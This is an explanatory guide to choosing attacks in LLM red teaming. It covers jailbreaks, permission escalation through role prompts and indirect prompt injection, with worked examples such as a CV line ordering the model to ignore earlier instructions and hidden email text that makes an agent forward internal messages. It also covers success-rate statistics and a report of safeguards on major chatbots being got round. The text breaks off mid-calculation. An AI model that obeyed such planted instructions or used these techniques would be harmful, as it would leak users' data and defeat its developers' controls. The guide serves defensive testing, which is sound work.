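# Choosing which attacks to test in LLM red teaming: jailbreaks, permission escalation through role prompts, and instructions hidden in documents

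## Attack families, instruction sources and permissions in an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write replies. An LLM application is a product that a developer builds around such a model, such as a support chatbot, an email assistant or a coding tool. Besides the model, it contains the developer's instructions, data sources the model can draw on, tools the model can call, filters for inputs and outputs, and access rules for who may see or do what. Red teaming an LLM application means attacking it to find out how it fails before someone hostile does.

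*AI security testing*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lays out the usual order of work. Testers set objectives, study the system, list likely threats, write attack scenarios, run them, judge how serious each successful attack is, and retest after repairs. OWASP also asks them to send their attacks through the application's own interface, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. Testing the model alone leaves out the filters and access rules that might stop an attack, as well as the documents and tools through which many attacks arrive.

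### What the model reads, and with what authority

A company might use an LLM assistant to help recruit staff. The developer's system prompt, which the model receives first, instructs it to summarise each applicant's strengths and weaknesses. When a recruiter types a request, the application fetches the applicant's CV, looks up the vacancy, and may add notes stored during an earlier session (its memory). To look up the vacancy, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for other software to perform an action. The application adds the result to the conversation as another message and runs the model again. An application that takes actions through tools is called an agent.

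All of this text reaches the model as a single stream. Labels such as "system", "user" and "tool" mark where each message came from, but Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) stress in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that the labels are conventions and that nothing in the model's architecture separates instructions from data. Model makers therefore train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions prevail when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts fixed rules first, followed by messages from OpenAI, the developer and the user, in that order. Tool results and quoted text have no authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, condensed several vendors' documents into one set of tiers, shown here with the recruiting assistant as an example.

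| Authority | Text that carries it | In the recruiting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training | Refusal to help build a weapon |
| Full | The platform provider's system prompt | Provider-wide rules, for instance for younger users |
| High | The developer's prompt and most tool definitions | The order to summarise applicants |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings | The recruiter's request |
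| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's own earlier replies and working notes | Its summary of the previous applicant |
| None | Retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, tool results, automatically stored memory, messages from other agents, quoted text | The CV, the vacancy record, last week's notes |

The tiers are a summary that no standards body has adopted, and sources name them differently. OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages, while security writers usually use "system prompt" to mean the developer's text.

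A model summarizing a CV should use its contents but disregard any instructions in it, unless the developer or user has given the document authority. For example, a user who asks an agent to work through the to-do list in a file wants it to follow that list. A tester therefore has to know what the developer and user asked for before counting an obeyed instruction as a failure.

Models learn the hierarchy in training, and it can fail. Serpa and colleagues placed a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each model in a catalogue of 363, with an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get each model to print the code. It succeeded with 296, while 50 were still in the queue and the team had discarded the other 17. Because one leak was enough to count, the result shows that the hierarchy fails at least once in most of these models, but not how often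 it fails in any one of them.

### Three families of attack

An attack family is a group of attacks that cross the same boundary. Three families are relevant to most applications, and they differ in who the attacker is and which text carries the attack.

| Family | Usual attacker | Where the attack text sits | Boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user | The user's message | The model's safety training |
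| Permission escalation through role prompts | A user with limited rights | The user's message | The user's permissions |
| Instructions hidden in documents | An outsider who can place text where the model will read it | A document, web page, email or tool result | The line between data and instructions |

A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safety training tells it to refuse, such as working malware. This boundary is part of the model, so it applies in every application that uses the model. It covers less than people tend to assume, because model makers leave much to the user's choice. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, helping with a bomb is a hard boundary, but the model should generally insult a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request.

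Permission escalation means gaining access to data or actions that the requester isn't authorized to use. For example, a recruiter might be allowed to read applications for her own department but not the salary file. In a role prompt, the user tries to get past that limit with a claim of status. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish three ways to do this. The user can state in plain prose that she is an administrator, tell the model to adopt a persona without restrictions, or format her text to look like a system message.

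The success of these attacks depends on where the developer put the access rule. If software checks the recruiter's login each time the model requests a salary record, she may persuade the model and still not get the record. If the rule exists only in the system prompt, persuading the model is enough. OWASP therefore has testers send crafted tool calls directly to the access-control software, bypassing the model, and separately has them log in as a low-privilege user and try to reach material meant for others. The standard for document search is stricter, because the test fails as soon as the search returns a passage the user is not allowed to see, even if the model then declines to use it.

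*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also uses the term "privilege escalation", but there "privilege" means the model's willingness to do things it has learned or been told not to do. A model that swears despite instructions not to has escalated its privileges in that sense, even though the user still can't access any additional files or take any new actions.

Instructions hidden in documents are called indirect prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's, and it is indirect when the text is in material the model reads while doing a task. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a harmless example, a CV containing a line with instructions to ignore earlier instructions and declare this candidate the best fit. Injections can do more harm when the model is an agent. The system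 card (a public safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 model describes an email whose hidden text asks for the last month of internal messages. When the owner of the inbox asks an agent for a summary, the agent reads the hidden text and may forward the messages as though the owner had asked for that. The attacker needs no account in the application because the agent acts with the owner's permissions, and the attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

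### Where jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap

A prompt injection can also be direct, meaning that the attacker types it into the user's message. Direct injections can be confused with jailbreaks. In 2023 a customer told the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville to agree with anything he said, and it accepted his offer of one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the documentation of a testing tool, presents the case as a jailbreak. Serpa and colleagues list it as a case in which the attacker overrode the bot's core directives. Their description fits better because no safety training teaches a model to refuse to sell a car cheaply, so the customer broke only the dealership's rules.

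Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding a developer's or user's instructions with the attacker's text. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak. Using role play to request forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", applies much the same test. In Willison (2024), he complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. In a passage reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he insists that an attack is a prompt injection only if it joins untrusted text to trusted text.

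Other researchers classify these attacks differently. Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the subset of prompt injection that aims at harmful output. This causes few problems inside an application, where a jailbreak usually also pulls the model away from its assigned task. But it fits jailbreaks of a bare model poorly, because a bare model has no assigned task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes the two by the attacker's objective and notes that the jailbreaker is typically the user.

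An attack can be both an indirect prompt injection and a jailbreak. Suppose an applicant hides a paragraph in a CV that gets the recruiting assistant to write racist abuse about the other candidates. This is an indirect prompt injection because the model obeyed text that arrived in a document. It is also a jailbreak, though by someone other than the user, because the model produced something its safety training tells it to refuse. If the recruiter had typed the same paragraph into a bare model, it would have been only a jailbreak. *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats the two as successive steps, in which the injection brings the attacker's text into the model's context and the jailbreak then loosens the model's restraints. A team that finds such an attack should record two failures, because fixing either one would stop this attack but leave the other open to attacks that need only that weakness.

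### Goal, delivery, construction and harm

Much of the confusion comes from lists of attacks that mix goals, delivery routes, constructions and harms. In the CV attack from the DataFilter paper, the attacker's *goal* is a top rating, and the *delivery* route is an uploaded file. The *construction*, meaning the way the text is built, is a plain command to drop earlier instructions. The applicant could replace it with a false claim of authority, or with the same command in code, without changing the goal or the route. The *harm* is the real-world result, perhaps an interview for the wrong person. Harm depends more on the application than on the text. For example, an instruction to email the salary file to an outsider does nothing in an assistant that cannot send email.

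MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, mixes how attacks are constructed, how they are delivered and what they are for. Its common strategies include role play and encoding, which are constructions, and escalation over many turns, which Damianakis and Psounis count as delivery. The entry also covers changes to the model's weights, which involve no prompt, and gives purposes ranging from harmful content to leaked data and the misuse of tools. Such mixing is common. Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies and labelling schemes, and 709 of them described something other than construction.

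Mixing attack goals, channels and techniques in one list causes double counting when a team divides its testing hours. "Data theft", "malicious email" and "false authority" look like three tests, but a single email that claims to come from the head of IT and asks for a customer file would fit all three. The mixture can also hide gaps, since a team may try ten techniques through the chat window and never send one through a document.

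### Success rates, and why a team has to choose

Models answer with some randomness, so the same attack can fail on one try and work on the next. Testers therefore report attack success rates. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Each test scenario combines a particular task with a particular attack goal, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

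The share of attempts that succeed can be far lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker, given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and in 31 of the 40 scenarios when the product's extra detectors for injected text were off. With the detectors on, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and in 18 scenarios. In tests where the agent operated a computer's screen, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, but they were in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios. The coding figures measure the whole system of models and filters rather than Fable 5.1 alone, because a safety filter had routed 95% of the answered requests to an older model. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. This is consistent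 with OWASP's advice to test the production setup.

Why the scenario-level rate climbs is simple arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attack's success rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts behind it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each forbidden request, while the second method's score was based on one. They calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In their own experiment, they put 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high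 randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, though that study judged success somewhat differently.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt worked. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected measured rate is then *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

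Some red teaming aims only to show that an attack can succeed, not to measure how often it does. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a single success can serve as an existence proof, and one may be enough if it leaks a salary file. The team still has to choose which attacks to try, because it cannot test every input. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. An input of 50 tokens can therefore take (10^5)^50 = 10^250 forms, which makes random search impractical. Most informed attempts fail too. Damianakis and Psounis examined distinct submissions to two public attack competitions and found that about 2% reached their objective. They expect the successes to gather around a limited number of recurring constructions, which they have catalogued.

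Repeated runs then use up the limited testing budget. If an attack works on 1% of tries, a team has to run it 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Three thousand attempts would be enough to test ten candidate attacks this way.

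## Starting from possible harm or from a standard list of risks

A team with 3,000 attempts and room for ten candidate attacks still has to decide which ten to run. Some teams start with the damage the application could do and work back to the attacks that would cause it, because they worry that testers will waste time on failures that hurt nobody. Others worry that testers will forget something, so they work through a published list of risks or techniques.

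### Working backwards from harm

Microsoft's AI red team starts from possible harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) bases its advice on more than 80 operations the team ran between 2021 and October 2024. The team describes every case with the same five components. The *system* is the model or application under test, and the *actor* is the person the testers imitate. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* are the stages of an attack, the methods used at each stage and the exact steps for repeating it. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the resulting damage. The table uses these components to describe an imagined email assistant and two cases from the team's own work.

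| Component | Email assistant | Chatbot | Video service |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | A general chatbot | An application that processes uploaded video |
| Actor | A scammer | A user in distress, with no hostile intent | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | An email with a hidden order to ignore earlier instructions and show a link | Conversations of many turns about grief or self-harm | A scan of the application's services, then the upload of a crafted video file |
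| Weakness | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | Poor safety training | An outdated video component that lets outsiders send requests to internal systems |
| Impact | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks | Damage to the user's mental health | Access to internal resources |

In the email example, the scammer's link appears in the assistant's reply, and the harm depends on where the link leads. The other two cases involve no prompt injection. The distressed user is not attacking anything, and the developers of the video service fixed its flaw by updating and isolating an ordinary software component. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it.

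Impact comes last in the scheme, but they advise choosing it first because the findings are then more likely to matter outside the test. Suppose the company with the recruiting assistant most fears a leak of its salary file. An applicant could try to get the file by hiding instructions in a CV, or a recruiter could claim to be an administrator. If the document search ignores her permissions, a recruiter could also just ask for the file. That last route is easy to overlook because it needs no trick. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) mentions Microsoft Copilot exploits, released at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly used weak search permissions rather than a flaw in the model. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon would not expose the salary file, so this team would leave it for later unless the company also feared embarrassment.

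Bullwinkel and colleagues find the impacts worth testing by asking what the system can do and where people use it. The system's limits also rule out some tests. Larger models can often read Base64, an encoding that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker can use it to pass them a malicious instruction. A small model that cannot decode the string cannot follow the instruction, so testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste the team's time. If a small model has only a rudimentary knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, testing whether it helps people make them would probably waste time too.

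More capable models can need more testing. In Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed users' instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. A team that dropped a test because the model was too weak should restore it when the developer moves to a stronger model. The team can quickly check whether a model can read encoded text by giving it a few harmless encoded sentences.

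A model's capabilities alone are a poor guide to the damage it could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the same model used as a creative writing assistant and as a tool that summarises patient records. The model has the same weaknesses in both uses, but an error in the medical summary can do much more harm.

### Simple attacks and chains of weaknesses

After choosing a harm, the team still has to choose a technique. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly calculates how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of the desired answer and keeps a promising change. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well and sometimes better. In one operation, a model that accepts both text and images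 usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers overlaid the instructions on an image as text.

They give no success rates for the comparison, so it rests on the judgement of experienced testers rather than measurement. They also cite work by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues on phishing pages that had got past a machine-learning detector. In 100 suspicious samples, the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. This supports the narrower point that real attackers tend to use techniques that take little effort. Both findings are compatible with automated testing. Microsoft's open-source tool, PyRIT, rewrites prompts, applies encodings and runs attacks over many turns, and the team says it could no longer cover its workload by hand.

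Simple attacks can also do more damage in combination. In another operation, the team first used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal Python functions. The team then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote all the injections by hand. A tester who stopped after the first step would have reported only leaked function names, which sounds like a minor finding.

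### Modelling a particular attacker

A red team that knows which harm to test for still has to work out who would cause it and how hard they would try. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should profile specific adversaries, as red teams for conventional software already do. A profile covers the attacker's goals, resources and usual methods. The team builds it from reports about real attackers and from the system's own records, keeps it up to date, and imitates that attacker closely.

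With the recruiting assistant, an applicant who wants an interview controls one CV and never sees what the assistant writes about it. A dishonest recruiter can send many prompts, read each reply and adjust. If an attack works on 1% of tries, the applicant will probably fail with their single try, while the recruiter can keep trying until it works. The applicant's trick becomes a serious risk if hundreds of applicants copy it from a forum. A team that listed only "hidden instructions" and "role prompts" in its test plan would miss these differences.

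Sinha and colleagues say that AI red teams seldom do this work. They cite an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the stages in which a team agrees the terms of the exercise, scans the system or analyses its vulnerabilities, and the cyber papers did not describe any attacks on AI components. Sinha and colleagues add that jailbreak research often leaves the attacker undefined, focuses on small gains in success rate and ignores easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search.

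The counts cover only published papers, and researchers who introduce a new jailbreak have little reason to report a planning meeting. Companies may do more of this planning than they publish. For example, Microsoft's scheme includes a field for the actor in every case, although "scammer" is much less detailed than the descriptions Sinha and colleagues have in mind.

They also report an opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that rules borrowed from cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the model or in the software around it. That is a good reason to test the whole application. The argument helps less with the distressed user in Microsoft's case, because no profile of an attacker would have led a team to consider her.

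### Turning published lists into tests

OWASP's guide divides testing into four phases and gives a checklist for each.

| Phase | What the team tests | Examples from the checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model on its own | Jailbreaks, recovery of the system prompt, biased answers |
| Implementation | The filters, document search and access controls around it | Role-play bypasses, poisoned documents, privilege escalation |
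| System | The rest of the application and its suppliers | Getting the application to run code that the model wrote |
| Runtime | The people and other software that use the output | Impersonating an authority, staff who trust the output too much |

The checklist for the model phase alone has 68 tasks under eight headings. Running just one attack per task 299 times each, to catch a 1% success rate, would take 20,332 attempts, so a team with 3,000 could not cover the list this way. OWASP instead tells teams to begin with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data.

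Most of the tasks are only a few words long, such as "Testing system prompt recovery", so the tester still has to turn them into attacks. OWASP's separate guide, *AI security testing*, describes how to do that for prompt injection. The tester collects known attacks from a public repository or a tool and checks that they cover the main strategies. The tester then sets aside attacks whose consequences the organisation would accept, and adapts the rest to the application. For a car dealership's chatbot, that might mean trying to make it quote a price. Where possible, the tester pairs each attack with a detector, such as a search for a telephone number that should not appear in the reply.

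MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which includes the jailbreak entry discussed earlier, groups attacks on AI systems by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given stage, and lists numbered techniques under each. A tester picks a technique, writes a procedure for the application being tested and records the technique's number with the result. *InjectLab* (2025) does something similar for prompt attacks. It was designed to fill a gap in OWASP's ranked Top 10 of risks for LLM applications, which lists risks but does not model how attackers behave. It breaks the risks down into small test cases that compare vulnerable behaviour with expected behaviour.

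The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life cycle at which they occur. It provides vocabulary but no ready-made tests, which a team can develop by combining attackers' capabilities with their goals. In the recruiting assistant, an applicant controls a document and a recruiter controls the chat. The team can ask how each could affect the assistant's availability, the integrity of its output and the privacy of its data. This gives six questions, each of which can become a test.

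Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) contains the most systematic version of this crossing. It names seven perspectives that every exercise must consider:

- toxic output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- robustness

The team considers each of the seven perspectives for three aspects of the application: how it uses the model's output, what sources the model consults, and the model itself. For each combination, the team asks whether an attack can get in, whether the model will produce the bad output, and whether that output will get past the final checks. That makes 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 questions. The guide's tables give example answers to nine, and the team works out the rest.

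In one worked example, an organisation's assistant searches an internal database. The testers first check whether the database holds more confidential information about members than it needs. Next they pose as a member and try to get the model to disclose another member's details. Finally they test whether those details would get past the output filter. The testers can use the three results to identify what needs repair, which they could not do with a single test of whether the data leaked.

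### Comparison, records and reminders

A fixed list makes results easier to compare. OWASP notes that a team can run the same prompts on several models, or on one model over time to see whether its behaviour has drifted. Comparing different applications is harder. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot. Its attack success rate means little unless the test prompts concern banking, and comparing it with the rate for an unrelated application can mislead. Tailoring attacks to each application makes the tests more relevant but makes their results somewhat harder to compare.

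Lists also leave a record that other people can check. OWASP tells people testing agents to state which kinds of threat they did not test and to treat those gaps as findings. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants high-risk scenarios in the report even when the team decided not to run them. If a report says only that the team found no serious problems, a manager can't tell whether anyone tested document uploads.

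Such records depend on consistent labels. Bullwinkel and colleagues tag their cases with ATLAS numbers where they can. They give their image attack the number for prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because a user sent it to a bare model to get forbidden content. They label the conversations with distressed users "LLM Roleplaying" and give them no number. Someone who counted the numbers to see what the team had covered would put the image attack in the wrong family and might miss the conversations.

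The best argument for a standard list is that it can include risks testers would not have thought of. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that most AI experts overlook insiders and that most testing is in English. A team of English speakers working backwards from a data leak might not think to test other languages. OWASP's checklist for the implementation phase includes testing whether safety rules hold across languages, and Microsoft's chained operation began with that kind of weakness.

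### What each approach misses

Harm-led testing can miss an attack even when the team has thought of the right harm. Microsoft's image jailbreak led to illegal content, a harm any team would list, but that harm gives testers no particular reason to try images. The testers discovered the weakness after trying a variety of techniques. OWASP's guide would have led them to it more directly, because it tells testers to try every kind of input the model accepts.

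A harm that nobody has imagined is a more serious gap, and Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that anticipating real-world impacts is often difficult. A list helps only if its compilers thought of the harm. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, measure harms that people already recognise, so Microsoft's team also explores new abilities directly. To study persuasion, it assured a model that no user would come to harm, gave it a scammer's objective and some persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software. This produced an automated system that could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The system relied partly on a jailbreak, but a list entry for "jailbreak" would not have described the danger.

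Working from a standard list wastes effort when its entries do not fit the application. OWASP's system checklist includes probing patterns in power consumption and graphics processor use. A company that rents its model over the internet cannot measure either, and the supplier's terms may forbid trying. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that outsiders can usually test a commercial model only through its inputs and outputs. Because they do not know what data it was trained on, they also struggle to check whether it leaks personal information from that data. Some entries matter only for certain designs. For example, an attacker has little chance of reaching other resources through a model that cannot consult a database or the internet.

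The harm-led team can drop such entries quickly, but only if it has understood the application correctly. For example, it might rule out data theft by email because the recruiting assistant has no email tool, but overlook a calendar plug-in that can send invitations to outside addresses. The team would then leave a working attack untested. This is why the Japanese guide has testers collect the permissions of every plug-in before they write any attack scenarios.

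Majumdar and colleagues object to both approaches. They accept that frameworks such as MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, can structure and automate much of what companies call AI red teaming. But they think red teaming proper also means questioning the assumptions behind a system, starting before anyone builds it. In the recruiting case, someone should ask why the assistant can reach the salary file. If it doesn't need to, removing its access prevents every attack that would reach the file through the assistant, including attacks that nobody has listed. This is good advice for a company that brings in its red team early, but a team that arrives a week before launch may only be able to choose which attacks to run.

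### How teams combine the two

Evidence about what working teams do is mostly qualitative. In the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025), participants from firms that test other companies' AI systems described red teaming as simulated attacks meant to find technical risks. Five other participants emphasised finding harmful content before it could do damage. These answers suggest that teams narrow their choice of attacks according to how they see their job, before they consult a catalogue or list possible harms. The interviews cannot show how common each approach is.

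Companies' own accounts describe combining the two approaches. Microsoft chooses an impact first and adds catalogue numbers to the techniques it uses. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends modelling threats before an exercise to decide which subjects deserve attention, based on factors such as where the developers expect new abilities, which content policies have caused trouble before and how people are likely to use the system. It also lists possible areas for testing, each with questions and threat models to consider. OWASP has since written a longer manual, which it opened for public comment in 2026. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers first map every point at which someone can reach or influence the application, then apply the published lists of threats to that map to produce a test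 plan.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) combined the two approaches to analyse a healthcare assistant. They first listed threats from ATLAS, OWASP's Top 10 and conventional security, and assigned each to one of eight boundaries between parts of the system. They then chose three harmful outcomes to prevent: interference with medical procedures, leaked patient records and loss of access to the service. For each outcome they drew an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below.

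At an OR branch of an attack tree, any one step is enough. At an AND branch the attacker needs all the steps, and at a sequential AND they must also happen in order. In a simplified tree for leaked records, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model as a prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting the connection, and then carry out a prompt injection. Stronger encryption would hinder only the interceptor, while a defence against injections would make both routes harder. A team with time for one test would therefore learn most from testing the injection, which both routes share.

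Nagaraja and Bahsi found that many separate threats converged on a few main attack routes with shared weak points. If this holds elsewhere, a team with few attempts could run a handful of well-chosen tests instead of working through a long list. But they modeled a representative system and did not attack a running one. Where no recorded software vulnerability matched a step, they had to make assumptions about how easy that step would be to exploit.

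The order in which a team considers harms and lists matters less than its reasons for removing entries. If it removes every entry for which nobody can think of a harm, the list no longer helps it find harms it failed to imagine. A safer rule is to remove an entry only because of a fact about the application, such as the lack of a tool the attack needs, a model that cannot read the attack's encoding, or a source that outsiders cannot change. OWASP also allows testers to leave out attacks whose risk the organisation accepts, but has them keep those attacks for later in case the context or the organisation's tolerance for risk changes.

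A team can then try each remaining entry a few times before going deeper. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly recommends trying a broad sample of known prompt attacks first, then adapting the successful ones to the team's own scenarios. One reason is that a prompt that disables the developer's instructions can be reused in many different attacks, which saves work. Automated scans report many false successes, so experts have to check the promising ones by hand.

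A quick pass of this kind usually finds only the easier failures. Ten independent tries have an 89% chance of exposing an attack that works 20% of the time, but less than a 10% chance of exposing one that works 1% of the time. Finding rarer failures takes hundreds of tries per technique, which a small team can run for only a few techniques, so it has to decide which attack family to examine closely first.

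## The case for testing jailbreaks first

Jailbreaks require less from the attacker than role prompts or hidden instructions do. Anyone who can type a message to an application can try one, and can try again seconds after a refusal. A false claim of status helps the attacker only if the application holds something the user isn't allowed to have, and a hidden instruction needs a document or web page that the model will read.

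Attackers also don't have to invent their own jailbreaks, because people often publish prompts known to work on various kinds of model, as MITRE notes. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried common techniques on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, prompts asking for help planning violent attacks triggered safeguards on all four, including refusals and suspended accounts. GAO got round these safeguards, and each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours.

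A jailbreak can do harm through the model's reply alone. If the recruiting assistant writes racist remarks about an applicant, the company has a problem even if nobody has stolen a file. A jailbroken agent may also call tools for the attacker, which is why MITRE lists privilege escalation among the purposes of a jailbreak. MITRE's entry gives no figures on how often this happens.

A red team can also start testing jailbreaks on the first day, before it has test accounts with different permissions or a way to plant documents. It can reuse many of the jailbreak prompts on the next application.

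### Why jailbreaks work

*Jailbroken* (2023) traces jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. One is that developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker might ask for something forbidden and tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. That instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to write the phrase. The model then predicts each further word from the text so far, and because refusals seldom follow an enthusiastic opening, it is more likely to answer the forbidden request.

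Developers cannot remove the conflict by training the model to refuse more, because the model then starts to refuse ordinary requests. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, gives the example of a model that will not explain how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a running program.

The other failure is a gap in what safety training covers. A model learns to read from an enormous range of text, but its safety training uses far fewer examples. It may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual language or encoding without refusing it as it should. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques can succeed in combination even if defences stop each one alone. If so, a tester who drops each technique after it fails alone will miss some working attacks.

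### The main groups of techniques

Most jailbreaks of a finished application use a story, a disguise or a long conversation, or are found by automated search. The last group overlaps with the other three because automated search can find prompts that use any of those methods.

| Group | What the attacker does | Features that make it worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and fiction | Supplies a character, story or professional pretext in which the forbidden answer seems to belong | Creative writing, role play, tutoring, or users with plausible professional reasons to ask |
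| Disguised text | Encodes, translates or splits up the request | Support for many languages, image or file uploads, code execution, filters that look for particular words |
| Gradual pressure | Starts with harmless questions and goes a little further each turn, building on the model's replies | Long conversations or memory between sessions |
| Automated search | Has another model write prompts, read the replies and rewrite | An interface that lets one user send many messages cheaply |

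A jailbreak's pretext can be more convincing when it fits the application's purpose. A request for a violent scene is routine in a tool for novelists but suspicious in a banking chatbot, so testers of the writing tool should devote more of their attempts to jailbreaks framed as fiction.

### Setting up a simulation

The team first lists forbidden outcomes. For the recruiting assistant, the list might include insults about an applicant, advice on rejecting people by ethnic origin, and instructions for a crime. Without the list, people argue afterwards about whether an attack worked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic answered that it was not a real jailbreak.

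Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tried to get working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rejects one because it involved only finding and repairing a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, so no single reply broke a rule. But four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model's help, so a team that cares about what an attacker can build might count those four as breaks.

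The attacker in a simulation can be a person or another model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used uncensored models that anyone can download, so that the attacker would not refuse. Anthropic's automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target. It learns when a filter has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours, or about 88 an hour. At that pace, a team would use up 3,000 attempts in about 34 hours.

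A judge then decides whether each attempt produced a forbidden outcome. Sometimes a script can check this directly, as in one of Anthropic's tests, where the attacker must encrypt the files in a test directory. It is harder to tell whether a reply is dangerous or abusive, so teams use human readers, keyword rules, classifiers trained for the task, or a general chat model with grading instructions. Some keyword rules count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I am sorry".

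### Checking the judge

A judge that looks accurate on a balanced set of examples can be badly misleading when attacks rarely succeed. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compares a model judge with human labels on 279 replies. The judge correctly flagged 104 of the 122 real violations and wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 other replies. That makes *t* 0.852 and *f* 0.096 in the earlier formula for the measured success rate. The judge was correct in 87% of its 119 flags.

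Violations made up 44% of that set. Suppose the team uses the same judge on a stronger model, where the attack really succeeds 2% of the time. The formula puts the expected measured rate at

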